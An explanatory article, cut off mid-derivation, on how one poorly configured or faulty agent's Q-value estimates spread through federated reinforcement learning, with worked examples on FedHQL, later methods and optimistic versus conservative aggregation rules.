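# How One Unreliable Agent's Value Estimates Harm Agents That Learn Together

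## How agents learn action values and share them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns a task by trying actions and receiving rewards. Agents working on the same task can pool what they have learned, so each needs less experience of its own. Pooling also spreads their mistakes. In *FedHQL*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained five agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. One agent's neural network was too poorly built to learn the task, and under one setting of the pooling method, two of the other four agents did slightly worse than when they learned alone.

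The loss was small, but any loss is surprising because each agent balanced its own pole and the failing agent could not touch the others' carts. The agents shared only numbers. How a wrong number from one agent can worsen another's behaviour depends on what the numbers represent and how the agents use them.

### What an agent learns

At each step the agent is in some state (such as a self-driving car's position or a patient's health), picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The new state may be random, but its probability depends only on the current state and the chosen action. This setting is called a Markov decision process.

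An agent tries to maximize the sum of all its future rewards, because pursuing only the next reward works badly on tasks where rewards come late. In this sum, each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, and with γ = 0.99 it counts for about 90%.

The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the total discounted reward to expect from taking that action and acting well afterwards. The true optimal value goes by the name $Q^*$. As Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out, it is the only function that satisfies

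$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big],$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward, $s'$ the state that comes next and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over chance. An agent that knew $Q^*$ would have nothing left to plan, since the best move in any state is the one with the highest value.

The agent does not know $Q^*$ and has to estimate it. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved to converge, does this with a table that holds one estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

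$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The term in brackets is the gap between the target and the old estimate, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the agent closes.

### One update, and one bad number

In a corridor with two cells, A and B, the only move from A leads right into B and gives no reward. From B, moving right leaves the corridor and gives a reward of 1, while moving left leads back to A and gives no reward. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 1 for leaving, 0.9 for moving from A to B, and 0.81 for moving from B back to A.

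Suppose that partway through learning, α = 0.5 and the agent's table holds 0.8 for leaving, 0.2 for the move out of A and 0.5 for turning back. The agent steps from A to B. The best entry at B is 0.8, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This is 0.52 above the current estimate for the move out of A, so the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.46. The new estimate is closer to the true value of 0.9, even though the target was too low because the estimate for leaving was also too low.

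Bootstrapping means updating an estimate from other estimates, without waiting for the final outcome. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates it with a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home and is still stuck in traffic after 25. The driver now expects another 25 minutes and can raise the original forecast towards 50 before getting home. This is a sensible way to learn, but the accuracy of the first forecast then depends on the accuracy of the second.

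If the corridor table wrongly contains 5 instead of 0.5 for turning left at B, the same step from A has a target of 4.5. The estimate for A rises to 2.35, though no route through the corridor yields more than 1. At B the agent turns left, since 5 is greater than 0.8, and the target for turning left now uses the inflated 2.35 at A, so each wrong value helps keep the other too high. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action will walk back and forth twenty-two times before the estimate for turning left falls below 0.8 and it heads for the exit.

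The agent in that example keeps visiting the bad entry and so keeps correcting it, but this doesn't always happen. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied agents whose training data contained some states only as the last point of a short simulated run. The agents used the values of those states as targets for other updates but never updated the values themselves. On a simulated walking task, the agent's estimates grew so large that only rewards on the order of 100 million could have justified them, while the rewards in the data stayed below 10. In a small test environment, correcting the values of only those states fixed the problem.

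The maximum in the update makes matters worse because it favours estimates that are too high. If two actions are both worth exactly 1, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, the larger of the two estimates averages 1.1. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table, and overestimates can also spread between similar states. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) explains that raising the value of an action in one state also tends to raise it in similar states, which can then supply inflated targets themselves.

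How far an error travels depends on the discount factor, γ. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) describes errors at later states moving backward through successive updates, and each step back multiplies the error by γ. At γ = 0.9, less than 1% of the error remains after 44 steps, but at γ = 0.999, the value Fan and colleagues used for the pole task, about 90% remains after 100 steps.

Chen and colleagues show that one round of exact updates over every state and action multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ, so old errors die out. Watkins and Dayan's theorem says that the table converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the learning rate falls at a suitable pace and the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. A single agent with a table can therefore recover from any bad starting values, given enough time. But if each round also adds a new error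 of size up to e, the total can build up to e/(1−γ), which is 100e at γ = 0.99. A partner that keeps sending wrong values can be a source of such errors.

### Why agents pool their estimates

The reason to take that risk is that sharing can make agents' estimates more accurate. The same action in the same state may turn out well on one try and badly on the next, so a single agent's estimates are noisy. With T samples, the error of a lone Q-learner is of order 1/√T, so halving it takes four times the experience. If N agents independently collect T samples each, the error can fall to order 1/√(NT), as Maity and Mitra (2026) recount in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*. With 25 agents, that is a fifth of the error for the same T, or the same error with a twenty-fifth of the samples per agent. Averaging reduces the error because independent errors that are as often too high as too low mostly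 cancel.

Theorists call this a linear speedup, and it holds in several settings. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) extends it to agents that maximise their long-run average reward, and the number of communication rounds they need does not grow with the number of agents.

The guarantee is weaker for small groups than the formula suggests. Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, analysed the simplest case, in which every agent can sample every state and action at will. To bring the largest error below e, each of N agents needs on the order of

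$$\frac{|S||A|}{N(1-\gamma)^5 e^2}$$

samples, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The best bound for a single agent has the fourth power of (1−γ) in place of the fifth. Dividing one by the other, the group's guarantee beats the lone agent's only once N exceeds roughly 1/(1−γ), which means 100 agents at γ = 0.99. This was a large improvement all the same. Woo and colleagues calculate that an earlier analysis, for agents that learn from their own wanderings, promised a gain only above about |S|⁶|A|⁴/(1−γ)⁵ agents. For ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9 that comes to more than a trillion. Small groups can still gain in practice without any such promise, and most of the agents in FedHQL did.

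All of this assumes that errors cancel, but a systematic error does not. Suppose four agents are right on average and a fifth overestimates one action's value by 10. The plain average is then too high by 2, however many samples the other four collect. As Maity and Mitra describe it, collaboration reduces variance but can introduce bias. The bias does harm when it is uneven. If the fifth agent overestimated every action in every state by the same 10, the average would still rank the actions correctly and no agent would behave worse.

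### What passes between agents, and through what

The simplest way to pool experience is to send it all to one machine, as much of distributed reinforcement learning does. But hospitals cannot hand over patients' records, and a fleet of robots may lack the bandwidth. Federated learning was a response to such limits, in which participants share model updates but keep their raw data (*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, 2026). In federated reinforcement learning, agents learn in separate copies of an environment and send summaries to a server that combines them. Its uses include robot navigation, autonomous driving and electric vehicle charging (*Beyond Easy Clients*, 2026). Because the server never receives the experience behind an estimate, it is hard to check there whether the estimate is any good. In FedHQL, the server also has no information about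 what kind of network each agent runs.

Value estimates are the most direct thing to share. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2022) presents QAvg, in which each agent updates its own table of values for a while, the server averages the tables entry by entry, and every agent replaces its table with the average. A bad entry in one agent's table therefore shifts the same entry in all the others. The agents in FedHQL have networks of different shapes, so they answer queries instead. The server sends a state, and each agent returns its values for all the actions in that state.

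Agents can also share advice. One agent asks another what it would do in a given state, and the other recommends an action. Bad advice leads the receiver to make a poor move, but the receiver sees the resulting reward and can learn from it.

Agents can also share updates to the policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions. Jin and colleagues' second method, PAvg, averages tables of action probabilities much as QAvg averages values. Agents that don't need to keep their data private can share training samples, each a record of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The receiver uses these samples in its own update, so a false reward or next state corrupts the update's target, and bootstrapping then spreads the error to other value estimates.

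The effect of a bad estimate also depends on how agents share it. When they share through a server, one aggregation rule (the formula that combines separate estimates into a shared one) determines how much weight the bad estimate gets. In *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025) contrast this with networks in which agents communicate only with their neighbours and information spreads from one to the next. No single point in such a network receives every message, so each agent has to judge its neighbours' values on its own.

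In FedHQL and in Maity and Mitra's theory, the agents face the same task, with the same states, rewards and transition probabilities, but each acts in its own copy of the environment. An agent can therefore harm the others only through the information it shares. Agents that act in the same environment can also harm each other directly. For example, a warehouse robot that stalls in an aisle blocks the others and lowers their rewards. Cheruiyot and colleagues describe settings in which each agent's reward depends on the actions of all of them. In such a setting, a bad agent changes the true values that its partners are trying to learn, so a partner would be worse off even if it ignored all the bad agent's messages.

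### Four ways to be unreliable

An agent can mislead the others for quite different reasons:

- A badly configured agent has an unsuitable network or unsuitable settings, such as a learning rate that is far too high. It may never learn the task, however long it trains. The failing agent in FedHQL was of this kind.
- An undertrained agent has sound settings and too little experience. Table entries that it has never updated still hold their starting values, perhaps zero, and go into the average as though they were findings. More training cures this, but in the meantime everyone waits: Woo and colleagues note that under equal averaging the slowest-converging agent holds back the group.
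- A faulty agent has a broken sensor, a software bug or a bad connection, and the values it sends may have nothing to do with what it has learned.
- A hostile agent sends wrong values on purpose.

Badly configured and undertrained agents are honest in the technical sense, because they follow the agreed procedure. Theorists commonly model both faulty and hostile agents as Byzantine, a worst-case assumption under which an agent may send anything. Maity and Mitra assume that Byzantine agents know the environment, the algorithm and everyone else's data, that they can send messages of any size, and that their share of the group, ε, is below one half.

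If a server takes a plain average of N agents' values, one Byzantine agent can move the average by any amount by shifting its own value N times as far. The server can limit this by rejecting impossible values, since with rewards between 0 and 1 every true value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 that range is 0 to 100, so one Byzantine agent among five can still move the average by up to 20. Robust aggregation rules aim to reduce this influence by discarding extreme values or pulling them in before averaging.

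## The FedHQL experiment: one badly configured learner among five

Fan and colleagues developed FedHQL for groups whose members use different designs. One participant can run a large neural network, another only a small one, and neither wants to reveal the details. The server cannot average the weights of such networks, because a layer of 64 units and a layer of 8 have no matching weights. It queries the agents for their values instead, so it can detect a badly built agent only from those values.

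### One round of FedHQL

The server has its own copy of the environment and acts in it while the agents train in theirs. A round has five steps.

1. The server sends its current state $s$ to all $N$ agents. Each agent returns its value for every action in that state.
2. For each action $a$, the server computes the mean of the returned values, $\bar Q(s,a)$, and their standard deviation, $\sigma(s,a)$, which measures how much the agents disagree.
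3. The server gives each action the score $\bar Q(s,a) + \lambda\,\sigma(s,a)$ and takes the highest-scoring action in its own environment.
4. It receives a reward $r$ and reaches a new state $s'$. It then moves the mean for the action it tried 5% of the way towards the target $r + \gamma \max_b \bar Q(s',b)$.
5. The server sends the corrected mean to all the agents, and each adjusts its network to bring its own value for that state and action closer to it.

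Step 4 is the ordinary Q-learning update, with the group's mean in place of one agent's table entry and a learning rate of 0.05. Step 5 is a regression in which each agent reduces the squared difference between its own value and the server's, with its own step size. The optimism coefficient λ affects only which action the server tries in step 3. The agents never receive the score, and each has the same weight in the mean whatever λ is.

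Fan and colleagues call the scoring rule Federated Upper Confidence Bound, or FedUCB. The idea comes from the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine with the highest plausible payout either wins or learns that the machine is worse than hoped. In *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017) had already applied the same formula to a single agent that kept ten value estimates and played Atari games. With λ = 0.1, it scored best of four methods on 30 of 49 games.

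Those ten estimates came from the same kind of network and the same experience, but started from different random values. Where they disagreed, the agent had probably seen too little, so trying the disputed action was a good way to learn. FedHQL's agents can also disagree because one of them has an unsuitable network, so a large σ may reflect that agent's defects more than real uncertainty about the action.

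### Five learners and two tasks

Fan and colleagues tested FedHQL on two standard simulated tasks. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the agent pushes the cart left or right and earns 1 for every step, up to 500. In LunarLander, it fires a small spacecraft's engines to set it down gently. Crashes bring negative returns and good landings bring about 200. The five agents had these settings:

| Agent | Hidden layers | Activation | Learning rate | Exploration rate | Weights on CartPole |
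|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64, 64 | tanh | 0.005 | 0.01 | 4,610 |
| 2 | 128, 128 | ReLU | 0.01 | 0.1 | 17,410 |
| 3 | 32, 32 | tanh | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1,282 |
| 4 | 16, 16 | ReLU | 0.02 | 0.01 | 386 |
| 5 | 8, 8, 8 | ReLU | 0.001 | 0.01 | 202 |

The activation is the function each unit applies to its input. Tanh maps the input into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU keeps positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. The last column can be calculated from the layer sizes, since CartPole has four input numbers and two actions. Agent 5 has the smallest network and the lowest learning rate, a fifth of the next lowest. Because Agent 5 differs in both, either could be why it failed to learn CartPole alone.

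For comparison, each agent also trained alone as a deep Q-network, the neural-network form of Q-learning. Fan and colleagues ran the group with λ at 0, 1, 3, 5 and 10. They repeated each setting with five random seeds and drew 80% confidence intervals.

On both tasks, the five agents did better on average than agents learning alone, at every value of λ tested. On LunarLander, agents learning alone needed at least 1.6 million interactions, 40% of the full budget of 4 million, before their average return turned positive. With λ = 1, the group's average return was close to 100 after 800,000 interactions, or 20% of the budget.

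The results for individual agents on CartPole were less even. Agents 1 and 3 did slightly worse than they had alone at λ = 0, but better at λ = 1, 3, 5 and 10. Agent 5 gained the most, going from failure to near the maximum of 500.

Agent 5's recovery shows that 202 weights are enough to represent a good policy for this task, although the agent couldn't find one from its own experience. A likely reason is that an agent training alone computes its bootstrapped targets from its own bad estimates, while the server's targets come mostly from four agents that have learned something. The recovery also means that Agent 5's value estimates improved during training, which may be why the damage to its partners stayed small.

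### How firm the small losses are

The average gains are large and appear at every setting, but the losses of Agents 1 and 3 are slight, and with only five runs, a repeat might not show them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five published algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to see how much results depend on luck. The same algorithm's median score could differ by 20% between two sets of runs, even with 100 runs in each set.

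Researchers usually report 95% intervals, and with five runs a standard 95% interval is about 1.8 times as wide as an 80% one. Testing five agents at five values of λ also gives 25 comparisons on CartPole alone, so one or two results could easily fall slightly below the agent's baseline by chance.

FedHQL's learning curves plot the maximum mean return, the best average reached so far, so they can never fall. If a partner's bad values ruined an agent that had already learned the task, its curve would stay flat at the old peak. Agarwal and colleagues found that scoring by the maximum shifted results on their Atari benchmark by more than the real difference between the algorithms being compared.

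The experiment alone is weak evidence that Agent 5 harmed the other agents. Arithmetic gives a second reason to take the harm seriously, because it shows how one bad agent's value estimates pass into good agents' estimates.

### One disagreement, worked through

Suppose a state has two actions, left and right, whose true values are 10 and 8. Four agents estimate both values correctly. The fifth estimates left at 0 and right at 15.

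| Action | Four good agents | Fifth agent | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Right | 8 | 15 | 9.4 | 2.8 |

With λ = 0, the server compares 8 with 9.4 and tries right, the worse action. In general, it compares 8 + 4λ with 9.4 + 2.8λ, so it tries left once λ exceeds 1.4/1.2, or about 1.17.

Suppose the trial returns exactly the true value. The server then corrects the mean from 8 to 8.1 if it tried left, or from 9.4 to 9.33 if it tried right. All five agents then move towards the corrected number, say a tenth of the way. After a trial of left, the good agents' value for left drops from 10 to 9.81 and the fifth agent's rises from 0 to 0.81. After a trial of right, the good agents' value for right rises from 8 to 8.13 and the fifth agent's drops from 15 to 14.43.

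After a trial of either action, the good agents' estimates move further from the truth and the fifth agent's move closer to it. The good agents' margin in favour of left shrinks from 2 to 1.81 after a trial of left and to 1.87 after a trial of right. Optimism doesn't protect them from the fifth agent's errors, and here it makes the harm slightly worse.

Optimism changes which of the fifth agent's errors the group corrects. With λ = 0, the server keeps trying right, and its corrections bring the mean for right down towards 8 but never below it. The mean for left is also 8, so the server never tries left, and the fifth agent's 0 for left stays until that agent tries left in its own environment. Overestimates lead to trials that expose them, while underestimates make the trials that would correct them less likely, which is the usual argument for optimism. With λ = 2, the scores are 16 for left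 and 15 for right. The server tries left twice and then alternates between the two, so both of the fifth agent's errors shrink.

The agents' estimates converge on one another much faster than they converge on the correct values. If the agents did no learning of their own, each round on an action would reduce their disagreement by 10% but the error in their mean by only 0.5%. The disagreement would halve in about 7 rounds, and the error in about 138. A small σ late in training may therefore mean only that the agents have been copying one another.

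In FedHQL the good agents also keep learning from their own experience, which pulls their values back towards the truth. Suppose this pull is as strong as the pull towards the server's number, and the fifth agent's own training keeps dragging its value for left back to 0. The good agents then settle at about 9.1 for left instead of 10, and the fifth agent at about 4.1. An agent that never improves thus causes an error in its partners that no amount of training removes, though it is smaller than the error in the plain mean.

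### What one outlier does to a score

The same arithmetic works for an outlier of any size. Suppose that $N-1$ agents value an action at $v$ and one values it at $v+d$. The mean is $v + d/N$. Each of the agreeing agents lies $|d|/N$ from the mean and the outlier lies $(N-1)|d|/N$ from it, so the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left[(N-1)\frac{d^2}{N^2} + \frac{(N-1)^2 d^2}{N^2}\right] = \frac{(N-1)\,d^2}{N^2},$$

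and the action's score is

$$v + \frac{d + \lambda |d| \sqrt{N-1}}{N}.$$

With five agents the square root is 2, so an overestimate of 10 adds 4λ + 2 to the score and an underestimate of 10 adds 4λ − 2. An underestimate therefore makes the server less likely to try the action when λ is below 0.5 and more likely when λ is above 0.5. At λ = 10 the overestimate adds 42 and the underestimate adds 38, so the direction of the error and differences of a few points in true value hardly matter, and the server chooses the action where the outlier's error is largest.

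This limits what a larger λ can do. In the example, left wins at high λ only because the fifth agent is off by 10 on left and by 7 on right. If it valued right at 25 instead of 15, the scores would be 8 + 4λ and 11.4 + 6.8λ, and the server would try right at every λ. The corrected mean for right would then be above 11. A strong enough pull towards that mean would raise the good agents' own values for right above 10, and they would choose the wrong action too.

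A hostile agent could steer the server's trials to any action by sending a large enough number, and a fifth of that number would reach every other agent through the mean. Robust aggregation rules such as trimmed means address this weakness, but FedHQL does not use them. Increasing the group from five agents to ten helps somewhat, halving the outlier's effect on the mean and reducing its effect on the optimistic bonus by a quarter.

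### Why optimism might have helped

Fan and colleagues argue that Agent 5's poor estimates misled the others when the server relied on the plain mean, and that the exploration added by λ overcame this. But λ doesn't change how much weight each agent gets, and in the left/right example a larger λ did not help the good agents. If they are right, λ must help in a less direct way.

One such route depends on the kind of error Agent 5 probably made. With γ = 0.999, balancing the pole for the full 500 steps earns a discounted reward of about 394, and dropping it after 20 steps earns about 20. An agent that always drops the pole may well undervalue both actions by a similar amount. This error would be harmless in a plain average of whole tables, but FedHQL corrects only one action per round, so the error affects the two actions differently.

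The four good agents again value left at 10 and right at 8, but the fifth now undervalues both by 15, at −5 and −7. The means are 7 and 5, and the deviation is 6 for both actions. With λ = 0, the server tries left every time. Each round pulls the good agents' value for left down towards 7 and leaves their value for right at 8. If they again move a tenth of the way each round and learn nothing on their own, their value for left drops below 8 in the 13th round. All four then prefer right, the wrong action, until about the 80th round, when the server's slow corrections have raised the mean back above 8.

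With λ = 1, the server also starts with left, but each round shrinks the disagreement about left and so lowers left's score. After four rounds the server switches to right and lowers right's value as well. From then on it divides its trials to keep the two scores about equal, which holds the good agents' margin for left at about 1. At λ = 10 the margin stays at about 1.9, close to the true difference of 2. The optimistic server spreads the damage evenly over the two actions, so the good agents still rank left above right.

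This fits the results, where λ = 0 did harm and every value from 1 upwards did not. But the calculation covers only one state. The good agents' own learning would weaken the effect, and other errors by the fifth agent, like those in the first example, give different results.

The experiment has no run without Agent 5, which would be the simplest test of whether that agent caused the losses. Another useful run would let Agent 5 receive the server's values without contributing its own. If Agents 1 and 3 still did worse at λ = 0, something else would be the cause.

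The table of settings shows one possible cause of the two losses. Agents 1 and 3 use tanh networks, while the other three use ReLU. Networks with different activations generalise differently to states they have rarely seen, so the mean may have suited the ReLU agents better, with or without Agent 5. If the two losses had fallen at random among the four healthy agents, they would have hit this pair one time in six, so the pattern is weak evidence at best.

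The comparison with learning alone is also uneven, because the server in the pooled runs collects rewards from a sixth environment that the lone learners don't have. Some of the average gain may come from that extra experience, and a run in which the server tried random actions could help show how much.

### The theorem behind the score

Fan and colleagues justify the score with an upper bound on the true value. For any $c > 0$, with probability at least $1 - 3e^{-c}$,

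$$Q^*(s,a) \le \bar Q(s,a) + \sqrt{\frac{2cV}{N}} + \frac{3bc}{N},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the agents' values and $b$ is the largest value possible, with 0 as the smallest. The practical rule drops the last term and replaces the factor $\sqrt{2c/N}$ with λ.

The bound needs the agents' estimates to be independent and centred on $Q^*$. Agent 5 violated the second condition because it had not learned the task, so there was no reason to expect its estimates to be centred on $Q^*$. The other agents also violated it early in training, before they had learned much. The estimates stopped being independent after the first round, because step 5 moves all five agents towards the same number.

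Five agents are also too few for the bound to be informative. No value can exceed $b$, but the last term alone exceeds $b$ once $c$ is above 5/3, and the guaranteed probability at 5/3 is only 43%. For a 95% guarantee, the last term is below $b$ only with at least 13 agents. Matching λ = 10 to the formula gives $c$ = 250, which corresponds to no meaningful level of confidence. In practice λ has to be tuned by experiment, and the theorem gives little reason to expect the score to protect against a member like Agent 5. Rules that use a lower bound, the maximum or the median of the agents' values would need their own justification.

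### Later methods for mixed groups

Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *FedHPD*, object to two of FedHQL's requirements. The server must query every agent for every step it takes, which is slow when there are many agents or the connection is poor, and it needs its own environment throughout training. FedHPD removes both requirements. Before training starts, a simulated agent on the server generates a fixed set of 5,000 or 10,000 states, and all the agents receive a copy. The agents then train alone for several rounds. At regular intervals, each agent sends the server its probability of taking each action in each of those states. The server averages these probabilities, weighting every agent equally, and each agent adjusts its policy towards the average.

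Sharing probabilities limits the harm that one agent can do. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so on tasks with a fixed list of actions, one agent in ten can change the average for any action by at most 0.1. Q-values have no such limit unless the server sets one.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten different agents on CartPole, LunarLander and a pendulum task with continuous actions. Average reward over the whole of training rose on all three, and it rose most when the agents shared most often:

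| Training | CartPole | LunarLander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 243 | 38 | 154 |
| Sharing every 20 rounds | 287 | 61 | 266 |
| Sharing every 10 rounds | 320 | 84 | 293 |
| Sharing every 5 rounds | 338 | 92 | 327 |

One of the ten CartPole agents had the same 8×8×8 ReLU network as FedHQL's Agent 5 and half its learning rate. Like that agent, it was among the weak agents that gained the most. As in FedHQL, a few stronger agents lost. Agent 7 did worse than alone when the group shared every 40 rounds, and this group's Agent 5 did worse than alone when it shared every 80. Both have tanh networks, like the two that lost in FedHQL. Jiang and colleagues instead suspect that long gaps between exchanges caused the losses by lowering the quality of the average.

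They also acknowledge that equal averaging could pull everyone towards a poor policy when some agents lag far behind. They suggest that weights based on the quality of each agent's policy might help in extreme cases, but they did not test any. They did not compare FedHPD with FedHQL, because FedHQL works only with Q-learning and their agents learn policies directly. Instead, they compared FedHPD with DPA-FedRL, another method for mixed groups that relies on frequent queries. DPA-FedRL kept the well-configured agents stable, but it failed to speed up the badly configured ones and left some with worse policies. By contrast, FedHQL at λ = 0 rescued the weak agent but slightly hurt two good ones.

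*FedQHD* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) went back to sharing values but dropped the server's trials. Its agents turn each state into a long list of fixed random features and learn only the weights that convert those features into values. The server picks 200 states by random play and averages the agents' values there. Each agent then fits its own weights to the averages in a single calculation using ridge regression, which finds a close fit while keeping the weights small. This amounts to FedHQL with λ = 0 and no correction from the server, applied to many states at once.

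Hou and colleagues tested FedHQL with five agents whose lists ranged from 500 to 10,000 features. After 600 episodes of CartPole, the group averaged 351, against 24 for agents that learned alone. On LunarLander it averaged 102, against −175 for agents that learned alone, though a method that gradually trained each agent's network towards the group's average did better, at 131.

Their theory bounds how far an agent ends up from the best value estimate its own features allow. For each other agent, the bound includes that agent's weight in the average times the smallest error its features allow. With five equal weights, an agent with very poor features adds a fifth of that error to everyone else's bound. However, no experiment isolates such an agent. The reported returns are also averages over all five agents, so a small loss by one or two good agents, like the loss in FedHQL, would not be visible.

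## Optimistic and conservative ways of combining shared values

FedHQL, FedHPD and FedQHD all average what the agents send, and FedHQL adds a bonus for disagreement. A server could instead take the highest value, the lowest, the median, or a lower bound equal to the mean minus some multiple of the standard deviation. The maximum is optimistic because one agent's high estimate is enough to make an action look good, while the minimum and the lower bound are conservative because one agent's low estimate can make it look bad.

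### Six rules on the same choice

In the state from the earlier example, left is truly worth 10 and right 8. Four agents know both values, and the fifth values left at 0 and right at 15. In a second case, the fifth agent instead values left correctly at 10 and right at 20.

In a third case, only the fifth agent has an accurate value for left. Left gives a reward only at the end of a long route that the other four have never finished, so they still hold their starting value of 0 for it. The fifth has reached the reward and values left at 10. All five value right at 8. The table gives the scores of left and right under each rule and the action the server picks. Left is the correct choice every time.

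| Rule | Fifth agent: left 0, right 15 | Fifth agent: left 10, right 20 | Fifth agent alone has found left's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 and 9.4: right | 10 and 10.4: right | 2 and 8: right |
| Mean plus 2 deviations | 16 and 15: left | 10 and 20: right | 10 and 8: left |
| Mean minus 1 deviation | 4 and 6.6: right | 10 and 5.6: left | −2 and 8: right |
| Maximum | 10 and 15: right | 10 and 20: right | 10 and 8: left |
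| Minimum | 0 and 8: right | 10 and 8: left | 0 and 8: right |
| Median | 10 and 8: left | 10 and 8: left | 0 and 8: right |

No rule chooses correctly in all three cases. When the fifth agent reports a value of 20 for right, FedHQL's score fails for every λ ≥ 0, because the agents agree about left and so only right receives a bonus. The lower bound and the minimum handle that error easily, but they fail when the fifth agent undervalues left.

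If the fifth agent is wrong about only one action, the plain mean makes the server switch to right only when that agent undervalues left or overvalues right by more than 10. Under the minimum, undervaluing left by more than 2 is enough, and overvaluing right never causes a switch. Under the maximum, overvaluing right by more than 2 is enough, and undervaluing left never causes a switch. With the mean minus one deviation, the server switches if the fifth agent undervalues left by more than about 3.3, but never because it overvalues right. The conservative rules therefore fully protect against overestimates of right, but tolerate only a fifth to a third as much underestimation of left as the mean does.

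The lower bound penalises disagreement in either direction, so an agent that greatly overestimates the value of left pushes the server away from left. When the bound subtracts one standard deviation, this happens only if the overestimate exceeds 10.

The maximum and minimum are biased even when every agent is reliable. Suppose five agents' estimates are each off by 1, independently and with equal probability of being too high or too low. The highest estimate is too high in 31 of 32 cases, and its average error is +0.94, while the errors mostly cancel in the mean. If every round of learning repeated that bias, bootstrapping at γ = 0.99 could increase it to about 94.

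The median avoids this bias but uses data less efficiently. For five agents with normally distributed errors, its variance is about 1.4 times that of the mean, so the agents need roughly 40% more samples for the same accuracy. The median of means is a compromise in which the server divides the agents into groups, averages within each group and takes the median of the group averages. One bad agent can then corrupt only one group's average. Maity and Mitra (2026) use this method in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* and prove that, given unlimited samples, the system still reaches $Q^*$ when a small fraction of the agents are Byzantine.

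### A lone discoverer looks like a lone liar

The median fails in the third case because it follows the majority, and most of the agents have no information about left. No rule that uses only the five numbers can solve this problem. The values for left are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the server would receive the same numbers if left really were worthless and the fifth agent were broken or lying. Any rule gives the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them.

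To tell the situations apart, the server needs more information, such as how often each agent has tried left. Maity and Mitra's *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* extends its method to agents that each see only part of the environment. There, the server combines values only from agents that can visit the state and action in question. This removes the four uninformed zeros but leaves a single report, which is of little use if its sender may be hostile. The paper points out that when some agents are hostile, it is not enough for the group as a whole to visit every state and action, because some values are then impossible to estimate accurately.

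The other source of information is a trial. If the server or another agent can take the long route once, it will find out whether the reward is there.

### Five robots that merged their tables

Nair, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *On Decentralizing Federated Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Robot Scenarios*, tried merging action values by maximum and by mean on five simulated robots learning to avoid obstacles. Each robot had its own arena. One arena had no blocks, one had one block, two had two blocks each and one had four. After 500 steps, which took about half a minute, a program travelled from one computer to the next, merging the robots' tables of action values as it went. It then retraced its route and gave every robot the merged table.

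The sum of the values in the tables rose and levelled off with the mean, but dipped before levelling off with the maximum. Nair and colleagues attribute the dip to differences between the arenas. A move that is excellent in one arena may be poor in another, and a robot that tried it there earned less than the value in its table, so it lowered the entry. No robot was faulty, but a faulty robot's overestimate would spread in the same way, and the others could correct it the same way.

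When robots merge their tables by taking the maximum, an overestimate survives until every robot has corrected its own copy between merges. For example, five robots might all receive a merged value of 20 for a move whose true value is 8 for every robot. Four of them try the move often enough to bring their entries down to 8, but the fifth doesn't reach that state before the next merge. The maximum is still 20, so all five robots hold 20 again. Taking the mean would have given them 10.4.

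The mean had its own flaw here, because its result depended on the order in which the program visited the robots. Nair and colleagues describe each merge as an average of two tables, the one the program carries and the one it finds. Taken literally, this gives the first two robots a weight of one sixteenth each in the final table, the third an eighth, the fourth a quarter, and the fifth, which had no blocks in its arena, a half. A faulty robot at the end of the route would do eight times as much harm as one at the start, whereas the maximum doesn't depend on the order.

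### Why trials make optimism safe

The robots could recover from an overestimate because they kept moving, but many learners can't recover this way. For example, a hospital that wants to learn a treatment policy from its old records can't try treatments to see what happens. Learning from a fixed set of data like this is called offline reinforcement learning.

A short calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose a learner has an estimate $\hat Q(a)$ for each action and a margin $\Gamma(a)$, and the true value lies within the margin. Let $a^*$ be the best action. An optimistic learner picks the action $b$ with the highest $\hat Q + \Gamma$, so

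$$Q(a^*) \le \hat Q(a^*) + \Gamma(a^*) \le \hat Q(b) + \Gamma(b) \le Q(b) + 2\Gamma(b).$$

A conservative learner picks the action $c$ with the highest $\hat Q - \Gamma$, so

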